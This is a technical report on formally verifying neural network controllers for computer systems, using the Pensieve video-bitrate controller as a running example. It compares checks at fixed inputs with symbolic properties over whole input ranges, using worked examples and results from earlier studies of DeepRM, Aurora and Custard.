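# Point properties and symbolic properties in the verification of neural network controllers

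## What is a neural network controller, and what does it mean to verify one?

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that runs part of a computer system. At each step it receives a list of measurements, such as delay, throughput or queue length, and returns a control decision, such as a sending rate, a video quality or a share of radio capacity. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for such decisions by hand, but in recent years researchers have trained networks to make the decisions instead. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) reports that the trained systems match or surpass handcrafted ones.

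However, nobody can read the rules off the network. Code review and modular design help catch mistakes in ordinary programs, but they do not work on a table of learned weights. Formal verification instead either proves mathematically that the network meets a written requirement or produces an input for which it fails. How useful a proof is depends on the inputs it covers. An expert can check the controller at single states or over whole ranges of states at once. This report examines how much more the checks over ranges establish and how much more effort they take.

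### From measurements to an action

This report uses Pensieve, a controller for video streaming, as its running example. A video player downloads a film in segments of about four seconds and can request each segment at one of several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but takes longer to download. If the player's buffer (the video already downloaded but not yet shown) runs empty, playback stops. Pensieve picks the bitrate of each segment in turn.

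The measurements at one moment form the *state*, a vector of numbers. Pensieve's state has 25 entries in six groups, according to Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*:

| Group | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| Bitrate of the previous segment | 1 |
| Network throughput over the past eight segments | 8 |
| Download times of the past eight segments | 8 |
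| Current level of the playback buffer | 1 |
| Segments left in the video | 1 |
| Bitrates available for the next segment | 6 |

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) describes the last group as the sizes in which the next segment is available, while Zangooei and colleagues treat it as a list of permitted bitrates and assume that all six are permitted. The *action* is one of those six bitrates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 or 4300 kilobits per second (kbps), which correspond to picture resolutions from 240p to 1440p.

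Pensieve learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, set out the usual scheme. At each step the controller receives a state and takes an action; the environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the expected value of

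r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Pensieve's reward favours high bitrates and penalises both interruptions and abrupt changes of quality. Nobody tells the network which bitrate was correct in a given state. The literature calls the resulting map from states to actions a policy, and the thing that carries it out an agent; "controller" covers both here.

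Pensieve's last layer has six outputs, one per bitrate. During training, the software turns them into probabilities and draws a bitrate at random, so that it also tries bitrates that don't currently look best. After training, the usual practice is to choose the bitrate with the highest output, an operation called *argmax*. Suppose the six outputs, from the lowest bitrate to the highest, are 0.2, 0.9, 2.1, 2.0, 0.4 and −1.3. The third is the largest, so the player requests 1200 kbps every time this state occurs. A random draw would pick 1850 kbps almost as often as 1200 kbps. Argmax can also change the request abruptly. If a slightly different measurement raised the fourth output from 2.0 to 2.2 and left the others unchanged, the player would request 1850 kbps instead.

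Zangooei and colleagues observe that controllers in systems and networking mostly run deterministically once deployed, because this makes their behaviour reproducible and predictable. Some, such as those trained by Q-learning, need no conversion because they already estimate the long-run reward of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Where the action is a continuous quantity, such as a change in sending rate, the network outputs the action or its average directly, without an argmax.

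Using argmax assumes that the deployed controller always picks its highest-scoring output. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that many proposed controllers keep some randomness, which can stop an imperfect controller from getting stuck in a poor pattern of behaviour. Pensieve originally output a probability distribution, so they trained a deterministic variant to verify. A proof about that variant does not apply to a version that chooses bitrates at random.

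### What a verification query asks

A neural network computes in layers. Each node in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values from earlier nodes, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU function leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For a whole layer with weight matrix W, bias vector B and previous values V, the new values are ReLU(WV + B). The output layer is typically a weighted sum with no activation. A network built like this is called a ReLU network. A node is *active* when its sum is positive and *inactive* when its sum is negative. Once we fix which nodes are active, the rest of the network's computation is linear arithmetic.

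Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two nodes each, and one output. For the input (1, 1) the first hidden layer gives

ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5 + 1 + 2) = 0.

The second hidden layer gives

ReLU(−2·4 + 1) = 0 and ReLU(3·4 − 3) = 9,

and the output is 0 − 2·9 = −18.

Now suppose that the designer wants this network's output to be positive for every input. There are infinitely many inputs, so trying them all is hopeless. A verification query puts the matter the other way round and asks for a failure. It has three parts: the network N, a condition P on the input, and a condition Q on the output, where Q normally states the *negation* of the desired behaviour. The query is then

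does an input x exist such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold?

In the toy case, P places no restriction on the inputs and Q is "the output is at most 0". The program that decides the query, called a solver, returns SAT, short for satisfiable, along with an input that meets both conditions, such as (1, 1). Because the query describes a failure, SAT means that the requirement is violated. The input is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by repeating the arithmetic above. If no input met both conditions, the solver would return UNSAT, and the requirement would hold for every input that P allows.

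An example from Landers and Doryab shows how a verifier can reach an UNSAT answer. Two inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, a single node computes t = 2x + 8y, and the output is r = ReLU(t). The requirement is that r is never negative, so Q is r < 0. If the node is active, r equals t, which is positive. If it is inactive, r is 0. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many input pairs, and r is not negative in either, so the answer is UNSAT.

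The same form fits the requirement that Pensieve should not request 4300 kbps when the player's buffer is nearly empty and recent downloads have been slow. P could limit the buffer to four seconds of video, require each of the eight past download times to exceed four seconds, and give every other input its normal range. Q has to express that argmax selects the sixth output, which takes five inequalities on the outputs y₁ to y₆, from y₆ ≥ y₁ through y₆ ≥ y₅. Argmax can be written as these linear conditions only because the forbidden action is fixed in advance. An UNSAT answer would rule out 4300 kbps for every input that satisfies P, while a SAT answer would come with 25 input values that lead to it.

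Those 25 numbers may not describe a state that could occur. Most solvers accept only linear or piecewise-linear conditions, and some relations between measurements are neither. In Pensieve, for example, the amount of data in a segment is the product of throughput and download time, so the two depend on each other. If P leaves this relation out, a counterexample may pair a throughput with a download time that no real segment would produce. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the value of one of the dependent quantities in their queries. An UNSAT answer is valid even without the relation, because a proof that covers impossible states also covers the possible ones.

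The definition has changed little since researchers first applied it to reinforcement learning. Kazak and colleagues used it in 2019. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give an equivalent one, with a set of admissible inputs in place of P and a set of unsafe outputs in place of Q. They call this step-wise verification because it concerns one decision at a time. Verifying what happens over many decisions in a row is harder.

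### Tests, simulations and proofs

A test runs the network on one input and compares the result with what the tester expects, so it checks only that input. Pensieve's input space is far too large to test exhaustively. Trying just ten values for each of its 25 input variables would mean 10²⁵ combinations, which would take a machine evaluating a billion per second more than 300 million years. The inputs between those values would still be unchecked, and the argmax can still change there.

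A simulation runs the controller together with a model of its surroundings. For Pensieve, that means a simulated player on a simulated network. Unlike a single query, a simulation shows how decisions play out over time, but it covers only the states that its scenarios produce. Eliyahu and colleagues stress this weakness for network controllers because developers often train them in emulated networks and then expect them to work on real ones, where routes change and new traffic appears. Good results in training do not guarantee good results under significantly different conditions.

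A single UNSAT answer, by contrast, covers every input that P allows, including states that never appeared in training or testing. Kazak and colleagues identify this as the main difference between verification and the other two methods. However, the guarantee covers only the conditions as written. For example, a controller that always requested 300 kbps would pass the Pensieve query above but stream video poorly.

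### Hard in general, feasible for small controllers

Verifying a ReLU network is a decidable problem, meaning that some procedure will always reach an answer, given enough time. Verifying ordinary software is often undecidable. However, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) stated that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a yes answer is quick to confirm with the right hint, that the problem is as hard as any other with this feature, and that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

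The original proof had two gaps. Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the hint without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Their argument for hardness translated logical formulas into networks, but the true-or-false values in a formula did not correspond exactly to the real numbers inside a network. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired both parts. It uses a list of the active nodes as the hint. Given that list, the remaining problem is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time.

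The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU nodes. A network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive nodes, and a naive solver may have to check all of them before it can answer UNSAT. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes stays below some constant. It remains NP-hard, however, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

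These are statements about the worst case, and verification can be easier in practice. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. The solver still proved several requirements, including that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This was possible because many of the ReLU nodes were irrelevant to the search. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks of 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

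Controllers for computer systems are often of a similar size. Eliyahu and colleagues counted 48 neurons in Aurora, which controls internet sending rates, 20 in the job scheduler DeepRM and 384 in Pensieve, while the best verification tools at the time could handle tens of thousands at most. They attribute the small sizes to the inputs. An image classifier needs many layers to extract useful information from raw pixels, but experts have already condensed a controller's inputs into a few informative quantities, so the network has less to extract. Zangooei and colleagues add that these controllers also have few possible actions, with 6 for Pensieve and 30 for CMARS, which allocates radio capacity.

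These networks are small only in a relative sense. The larger of the two Pensieve networks that Zangooei and colleagues analysed has 103,174 parameters and, going by its layer sizes, 896 ReLU nodes, about three times as many nodes as an ACAS Xu network. In theory, it is worth trying a solver on a network of that size, but there is no guarantee that it will finish.

Meaningful inputs also make it possible to write requirements down. For example, "the buffer holds less than four seconds of video" is a single inequality on one input, whereas no one can define "a pedestrian is in the picture" as a short list of conditions on pixels.

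## What does a check at a fixed input prove, and how much does it leave out?

The simplest way to examine a controller is to run its network on one state. For Pensieve, the video controller, an engineer fills in 25 numbers, runs the network once and reads off the bitrate. This test shows which bitrate the network chooses for exactly those 25 numbers. If the last throughput measurement had been slightly lower, the network might have chosen another bitrate, and the test would not show that.

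### From a plain test to a point property

Measurements are never exact, so engineers usually want the action to stay much the same when the state changes a little. A *point property* states this wish for one fixed input. Write π(x) for the action that the controller takes at input x. The engineer fixes an input x₀, runs the network to find π(x₀), and requires that

|π(x) − π(x₀)| < d for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in every feature i.

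The *perturbation bound* ε is the largest difference allowed in any one feature. The *tolerance* d is the smallest change in action that counts as a violation, measured in levels when the controller picks from an ordered list such as Pensieve's bitrates. With d = 1, any change is a violation. Work on image classifiers normally uses this strict form, because labels such as "cat" and "lorry" have no order. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) calls it local robustness and defines it as the argmax at every input within ε of x₀ being equal to the argmax at x₀.

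The inputs within ε of x₀ form a box centred on x₀ with sides of length 2ε. In the verification query, P describes this box and Q describes a forbidden action. Running the network once on x₀ determines which actions are forbidden, so the argmax again reduces to linear inequalities. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska built such a check for Pensieve in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021). Their solver searches the box for an input at which the bitrate chosen at x₀ no longer has the highest output.

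Zangooei and colleagues classify the result of a query as *safe* (UNSAT), *unsafe* (SAT), or *unknown* (the solver ran out of time). For a point property, a safe result covers every input in the box, including those where all features shift at once in different directions, but no input outside it. It also doesn't show that π(x₀) was a sensible action. For example, a controller that requests 4300 kbps with an empty buffer satisfies the property if it makes the same request throughout the box.

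Safe boxes also differ in size from one state to the next. Dethise and colleagues looked for the smallest ε that changes Pensieve's decision at each of two states, expressing ε as a fraction of each feature's range. For an invented trace with constant throughput and an average buffer, the decision first changed at ε = 0.081. For a state from the test data, chosen because the network gave high probability to several bitrates, it changed at ε = 0.042. Both states would pass a check with ε = 0.01, but neither result can be used to predict the outcome at a third state, which might lie right next to a switch between two bitrates.

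### A fault that nine checks miss

A small made-up controller shows how a fault can slip between such boxes. It has one input x between 0 and 1, which we can think of as measured throughput, and three actions: 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high video quality. Its three outputs are

L₀ = 0.3 − x + 100·h(x), L₁ = 0, L₂ = x − 0.6,

where h(x) = ReLU(x − 0.72) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.73) + ReLU(x − 0.74).

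A network with a single hidden layer of four ReLU nodes can compute these outputs, and argmax picks the action. The function h rises from 0 at x = 0.72 to 0.01 at x = 0.73, falls back to 0 at x = 0.74, and is zero outside that interval. Multiplied by 100, it becomes a spike of height 1 in the output for low quality.

| x | L₀ | L₁ | L₂ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
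| 0.50 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | 1 |
| 0.70 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.72 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.73 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.74 | −0.44 | 0 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 0.90 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 2 |

Outside the spike, the controller switches from low to medium quality at x = 0.3 and from medium to high at x = 0.6, as it should. Inside the spike, it drops from high quality straight to low. On the rising side, L₀ overtakes L₂ where 99x − 71.7 = x − 0.6, at x ≈ 0.7255. On the falling side, L₂ overtakes L₀ where 74.3 − 101x = x − 0.6, at x ≈ 0.7343. The faulty interval is about 0.0088 wide, less than 1% of the range.

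Suppose an engineer checks this controller at x₀ = 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9, with ε = 0.01 and the rule that the action must not jump by two levels (d = 2). Each check covers an interval 0.02 wide, so the nine cover 18% of the range. All nine checks return safe. Seven of the intervals contain only one action, and the two around 0.3 and 0.6 each contain two adjacent actions, which the rule permits. The interval closest to the fault runs from 0.69 to 0.71 and ends about 0.016 short of it.

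A stricter rule would not have helped, because the fault would still lie outside every checked interval. With d = 1, the checks at 0.3 and 0.6 would return unsafe, but only because of the two switches the controller ought to make.

A larger ε would have caught it. With ε = 0.03, the check at 0.7 reaches up to 0.73 and returns unsafe. But ε sets both how much of the input space a point property covers and how large a disturbance the controller has to withstand. If an engineer expects measurement errors of 0.01 and raises ε to 0.03 only to cover more inputs, the check also requires the controller to withstand disturbances three times as large as expected, and a sound controller may fail it.

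### Box volumes in many dimensions

With a single input feature, the remedy is easy because fifty intervals of width 0.02 cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The interval from 0.72 to 0.74 exposes the fault, since the controller outputs action 0 at the centre and action 2 at the ends. But the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If we scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, a box with ε = 0.01 spans 2% of each feature's range. It fills 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of the input space with two features and 0.02ⁿ with n features, so covering the whole space takes 50ⁿ boxes.

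| Number of features | Share of the space in one box | Boxes needed to cover the space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| 9 (Aurora, the sending-rate controller) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 25 (Pensieve) | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 3 × 10⁴² |

The count for Aurora uses the nine-input version that Zangooei and colleagues analysed. Covering its input space at one box per millisecond would take about 62,000 years, and real checks are slower. Dethise and colleagues' two searches over all of Pensieve's inputs took 21 and 16 seconds, and each search involved several calls to the solver.

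The figure for Pensieve is somewhat too high, because not every input varies freely. If all six bitrates are always available, six of the 25 inputs are constants. The remaining 19 inputs give about 2 × 10³² boxes, which is still far too many to check.

Larger boxes also cover very little of the input space, mainly because there are so many features rather than because of the choice of ε. The box that Dethise and colleagues could certify around their invented trace spans about 16% of each feature's range. If we treat all 25 features as continuous, it fills no more than 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of the space. A box that spanned half of every feature's range would fill only about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

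*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers typically care about more than one box and would ideally like to understand all the relevant ones, but most verifiers check them one by one. It proposes verifying similar inputs in groups. This can save work on an existing list of inputs, but it does not add any inputs missing from it.

### Why even a full tiling is weaker than comparing all pairs

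Even if someone could check every box, each check would compare the inputs in a box only with the centre of that box. An engineer wants to know whether *any* two nearby inputs can lead to very different actions, and finding every box safe would not settle that.

Take another one-input controller, whose action rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2 as x grows, but where the stretch with action 1 is only 0.008 wide. Two inputs just outside that stretch, one on each side, are less than 0.01 apart, yet their actions differ by two levels. With ε = 0.01 and d = 2, this is the kind of jump that the rule is meant to forbid. There are two ways in which a tiling can miss it:

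- The stretch may contain the centre of a box. If action 1 runs from 0.726 to 0.734, the box from 0.72 to 0.74 has action 1 at its centre. Every input in the box is then within one level of the centre, and the check returns safe. The inputs 0.725 and 0.735 have actions 0 and 2, but nothing compares them with each other.
- The stretch may lie across the border between two boxes. If action 1 runs from 0.736 to 0.744, the box on the left has action 0 at its centre and contains only actions 0 and 1. The box on the right has action 2 at its centre and contains only actions 1 and 2. Both are safe, and no check compares an input on one side of the border with an input on the other.

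The tiling detects the jump only when the stretch lies entirely within one half of a box. Since the boxes are 0.02 wide and the stretch is 0.008 wide, this happens for one in five possible grid positions. In general, two inputs in the same safe box can differ by almost 2d, because each can be almost d from the centre in opposite directions.

Choosing d = 1 would close both gaps, but no useful controller could pass. Neighbouring boxes share a border, so an action that never changed within any box would be the same across the entire range.

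Directly comparing all nearby pairs of inputs avoids the problem, since neither input is fixed in advance. If every pair passes, every point property with the same ε and d also holds, because a box's centre and any other input in the box are a nearby pair. The range of inputs now determines the coverage, and ε only describes the disturbance. Local robustness cannot express this requirement, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls global robustness and classes as a relational specification, meaning one about how several runs of a network relate to each other.

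Symbolic properties are harder for a solver to check than point properties. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), tools for local robustness can handle networks with thousands of neurons, while tools for global robustness have been limited to tens at most. However, Zangooei and colleagues obtained many definite answers about pairs of inputs on networks with hundreds of ReLU nodes. The difficulty of scaling helps explain why most existing methods check neighbourhoods of chosen points.

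### What random testing adds

An engineer who cannot cover the space with boxes can still sample it. Suppose that N inputs, drawn independently from some distribution, all pass a test. If a share p of the distribution violated the requirement, the probability of N passes in a row would be (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After N passes, then, we can say with 95% confidence that the violating share is below about 3/N. For example, 3,000 passes put it below about 0.1%.

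This bound does not depend on the number of features, so sampling is useful where tiling is impractical. But the bound does not rule out violations. Pensieve makes one decision for each video segment of about four seconds, or about 900 an hour. If 0.1% of states violated the property, Pensieve would still make roughly one bad decision per hour of video, assuming that live states follow the same distribution as the samples.

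In the three-action example, a uniform random draw has about a 0.88% chance of landing in the faulty stretch, so it takes about 339 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. With ε = 0.01 and random centres, it takes only about 103 point checks to have the same chance, because a check also returns unsafe when its centre lies just outside the stretch. Nine such checks would find the fault only about 23% of the time, so the engineer whose evenly spaced checks missed it wasn't especially unlucky.

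A tester can also hit the fault without noticing it. On seeing action 0 at x = 0.73, the tester has to know that action 2 was expected there, or test a neighbouring input and compare. Faults that depend on a combination of features are much harder to hit. If a fault appears only when two features each lie in a stretch of this width, a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 39,000 uniform draws. With three features, it takes about 4.4 million.

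The choice of distribution matters as much as the number of samples. Uniform draws over 25 features consist largely of states that no real connection would produce, while draws from recorded traffic miss conditions that nobody has recorded yet. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, address the first problem by describing the meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program, which generates them by making random choices. To estimate small failure rates with fewer samples, they use multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and estimates the probability of each step in turn. They report that their method can find rare and varied counterexamples, but when it finds none, the result is still a statement about probability.

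Marzari and colleagues describe the same trade-off for reinforcement learning, where probabilistic verification estimates how likely an unsafe action is instead of requiring that none exists. A small estimated probability may be enough for a video service. It is less reassuring if an attacker can influence the measurements, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

### How often do real inputs fall inside certified boxes?

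The volume figures may make point checks look worse than they are. Real inputs are not spread evenly over the space, so boxes with negligible volume could still contain most of the states that occur in practice. Whether they do has to be measured, and the results usually reported do not include this measurement. *NLP Verification* (2024), a study of text classifiers, notes that papers in the field report *verifiability*, the percentage of the chosen boxes on which the verifier can prove the property. The nine checks above score 100% on this measure.

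Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distance between every two images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel. For each digit, even the two closest images were much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools. Boxes of that size around all of the training images therefore contained none of the test images, so certifying every box would prove nothing about the test images.

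Larger boxes did not solve the problem. Around one training image of a 1, Geng and colleagues found inputs within a distance of 0.2 that the network took for other digits, so a box of that size cannot be certified. In a follow-up, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, reported that even boxes with ε = 0.2 contain no MNIST test images at all. (They describe 0.2 as the competition's maximum, which differs from the figure in the earlier paper.)

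These zeros partly reflect how images work. Shifting a digit one pixel to the left changes some pixels from black to white, so the distance jumps to nearly 1 even though the digit looks the same. A controller's inputs are fewer and vary more smoothly, so a new state could well lie close to an old one. The follow-up paper includes an example closer to this case, from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. For one type of head-on encounter, certified boxes around three reference points cover 4.23% of the input region in which the network advises a weak left turn. This is only an illustration, and more points would cover more of the region. But it shows that boxes can also stay small when a network has only a few meaningful inputs, because each box has to stop at the nearest input with a different advisory.

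Both papers propose regions of another shape, defined by which of the network's ReLU nodes are usually active and which are usually inactive for inputs of one class. A verifier then tries to prove that every input with this *activation pattern* belongs to the class. For the digit 1, the 2022 paper proved this for a pattern that 959 of the 1,135 test images (84%) follow. The 84% applies only to that digit, although the paper's abstract gives it as a result for MNIST as a whole. The 2024 paper removed unnecessary nodes from the patterns and covered between 97% and 99% of the test images for the three digits reported in its main text. In the ACAS Xu example, the best pattern covered 32% of the weak-left region.

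A proof over an activation pattern can cover unseen inputs, but activation patterns are hard to use as requirements. They come from the trained neural network, and an engineer cannot tell from a list of active nodes which network conditions a pattern includes. A box over throughput and buffer level is much easier to interpret.

A box can also be fitted to the data. *NLP Verification* compares fixed-size boxes around individual sentences with boxes fitted around a sentence and several altered versions of it. The fitted boxes gave a better balance between what the verifier could prove and how well the proof carried over to other sentences.

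These measurements come from images, aircraft advisories and text, so they do not show what share of a network controller's live states would fall inside certified boxes. That share would depend on where the boxes are. Because there are so few boxes relative to the size of the space, it matters a great deal who chooses their centres and how.

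## How much did earlier checks of controllers leave to be chosen by hand?

Three studies from 2019 and 2021 applied formal verification to controllers for computer systems. In each, experts chose which situations to check and, in most cases, what the controller should do in them. These choices determined how much of the input space a proof could cover.

### Fixed queues for a job scheduler

Kazak and colleagues built a tool called Verily in 2019 and tried it on the job scheduler DeepRM. DeepRM's inputs describe how much processor and memory capacity is in use, which jobs are in the queue, and how many more are in a backlog behind it. At each step, DeepRM either starts one of the queued jobs or waits.

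The test cluster had 10 units of processor capacity and 10 units of memory. A small job needed one unit of each for a single time step, while a large job needed the whole cluster for 20 steps. Kazak and colleagues wrote down four situations in which the right action seemed obvious:

| Property | Capacity in use | Queue | Required action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50% | five small jobs | start one of them | violated |
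| A2 | 0% | one large job | start it | holds |
| B1 | 100% | five small jobs | wait | violated |
| B2 | 100% | five large jobs | wait | violated |

In all four, Kazak and colleagues set the queue and backlog inputs to exact values and let only the capacity inputs vary, within bounds that matched the situation. DeepRM represents capacity in a form meant for display, in which infinitely many input values can describe the same level of use. The queries took a few seconds on average, which Kazak and colleagues attribute to the small input space that remained. Surprisingly, even within this space, changing only input values that seem to matter just for display can trigger a bad decision.

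The proof of A2 applies to an empty cluster with a single large job in the queue. It does not cover a queue that also contains a small job, or a job that needs nine units instead of ten. An expert would have to write another property for each of these cases.

Kazak and colleagues also wrote two properties for Pensieve. The first requires it to request the highest bitrate when one segment is left, the buffer is quite full and all recent segments arrived quickly in high quality. The second requires it to request the lowest bitrate when the buffer holds less than four seconds of video and all recent segments arrived slowly in low quality. They fixed the previous bitrate and the number of remaining segments, and bounded the buffer level. Because their solver could not handle the product that links throughput to download time, they also fixed the download times and let throughput vary only within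 a matching range.

They repeated this for 160 different download histories per property, which took about 100 minutes each time. Both properties failed. In 55 of the counterexamples to the first, Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate instead of the highest. A counterexample is valid no matter how few histories they tried, but finding none in 160 histories would have proved little, because two possible values for each of eight download times already give 256 histories.

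Their check of Custard, which controls internet sending rates, left much more open. They asked whether Custard could get stuck in a steady state where it never changes its rate, even though the link has capacity to spare. They required packet loss to be zero, the received rate to equal the sending rate, and all past values of a measurement to be the same. This left two numbers free: the sending rate, which could be anything from 0 to 10⁹ megabits per second, and the latency, which could be anything from 0 to 100 milliseconds. The solver found no such steady state in about a minute.

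### Excellent and poor network conditions

In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues presented whiRL, a tool that can also follow a controller through several decisions in a row. The user must provide the network, lower and upper bounds for every input, the possible starting states, the rules for which state can follow which, a description of good or bad states, and the number of steps to examine.

Their version of Aurora, another controller of sending rates, has 30 inputs, the ten latest values of each of three measurements. The latency gradient indicates whether delay is rising or falling. The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive, so it is 1 when no packets are lost and 2 when half are lost. A positive output raises the rate, a negative output lowers it, and 0 leaves it unchanged.

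Eliyahu and colleagues wrote four properties for Aurora. All of them require every latency gradient to lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and every latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01. They differ in the sending ratios and in the output that counts as a failure:

| Property | Sending ratios | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all exactly 1 | output stays at 0 indefinitely | no violation found for up to 10 steps |
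| 2 | all exactly 1 | output is never positive | violated |
| 3 | all at least 2 | output is 0 or positive once | violated |
| 4 | all at least 2 | output is never negative | no violation for up to 8 steps, then timeouts |

In the counterexample to property 2, Aurora keeps lowering its rate on a perfect connection until it reaches the minimum and stays there. In the counterexample to property 3, it keeps its rate unchanged despite heavy and fluctuating losses.

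The constants in these properties matter as much as the ideas behind them. Under property 1, a controller is stuck only if its output is exactly 0, so one that raised its rate by a millionth at each step would pass. The region of "excellent" conditions is small. The latency gradient has the same range as in a point check with ε = 0.01 around zero, and the ten sending ratios are fixed. The region of heavy loss is much larger because each sending ratio can take any value from 2 upwards. Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of constants "fairly ad hoc". They suggest repeating a query with different constants, or developing methods to find the inputs for which a property holds.

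For Pensieve, they wrote one property for good conditions and one for bad:

- If the buffer always holds at least four seconds and every past segment took less than four seconds to download, Pensieve should not stay at the lowest bitrate. This failed for every length they tried, from two to eight steps. In the longest counterexample, Pensieve streams a 36-second video at the lowest bitrate, apart from its first segment, although the network could carry more.
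- If the buffer always holds exactly four seconds and past segments took longer than that to download, Pensieve should not keep choosing anything above the lowest bitrate. The solver found no violation for the same lengths.

Kazak and colleagues' similar property for bad conditions had failed two years earlier. It required the lowest bitrate immediately, whereas Eliyahu and colleagues' property requires it only eventually. The networks also differed, since Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own deterministic variant. Small differences in how experts word a requirement can therefore determine whether it is proved or violated, although here the change of network may have contributed.

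They also repeated the four DeepRM checks on a retrained network, and again one property held. They call it property 1 but describe the case of a single large job, which is property 2 in their list and A2 in the earlier study.

### Constants and ranges for Pensieve

Dethise and colleagues wanted network operators to be able to verify a controller without knowing formal verification. Their framework therefore offers a few building blocks that let an operator set an input to a constant, confine it to a range, restrict it to a list of values, or require that a particular output be the largest. The software can also read the limits of each input from a training dataset. If an input takes only a few distinct values in the dataset, the software allows just those values. Otherwise it uses the lowest and highest values as bounds. This method cannot discover relations between inputs, so an expert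 has to add those.

The robustness checks start from the two states from the previous section, the invented one with constant throughput and the one where Pensieve was undecided. The operator also has to decide which inputs may change. If throughput and download times can change together, the decision first flips at ε = 0.200 for the invented state and 0.062 for the undecided one. If only the buffer level can change, it first flips at 0.335 and 0.140, respectively.

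A second series of checks kept the same two states but let some of the inputs take any value in their valid range, as if those measurements had failed:

| Inputs that can take any valid value | Constant-throughput state | Undecided state |
|---|---|---|
| All throughputs | decision can change | decision can change |
| One throughput | decision stays the same | decision can change |
| All download times | no answer after an hour | decision can change |
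| Four latest download times | decision stays the same | decision can change |
| Sizes of the next segment | decision stays the same | decision stays the same |
| Previous bitrate | decision can change | decision can change |

These checks cover the full range of some inputs but fix the remaining inputs at one point. Dethise and colleagues mapped Pensieve's decisions in a similar way, varying throughput and buffer level while holding the other inputs at typical values.

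Earlier researchers had noticed in a limited set of recordings that Pensieve rarely chose the 1200 kbps bitrate. Dethise and colleagues used a solver to prove that this bitrate never had the highest output under conditions that seemed ideal for it, with throughput constant at 1200 kbps, a previous bitrate of 1200 kbps and a moderate buffer. They then removed as many conditions as they could. The final proof, their most far-reaching result, requires only that the four most recent throughputs equal 1200 kbps and leaves the other 21 inputs free.

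The paper's introduction goes further and claims that *no* input makes 1200 kbps the most likely choice. The proof later in the paper does not support this, since it does not apply if the recent throughputs were, say, 1190 kbps. The proof still covers much more than a check around one state. The fault also had practical consequences. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that other researchers improved Pensieve's performance by bringing back two bitrates that it avoided, 1200 and 2850 kbps.

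### Without labels, experts turn to extreme cases

In supervised learning, a dataset provides many input points to check, along with their correct outputs. For example, an engineer checking an image classifier can take a picture labelled "cat" and require the classifier to label all slightly altered versions "cat" too.

Reinforcement learning provides only rewards, so, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, no state has a predefined correct action. Suppose Pensieve's buffer holds 12 seconds of video and recent throughput was about 1500 kbps. Two experts could reasonably disagree about whether 1200 or 1850 kbps is the better choice, because that depends on how the network behaves over the next few seconds and on how much an interruption matters compared with a sharper picture.

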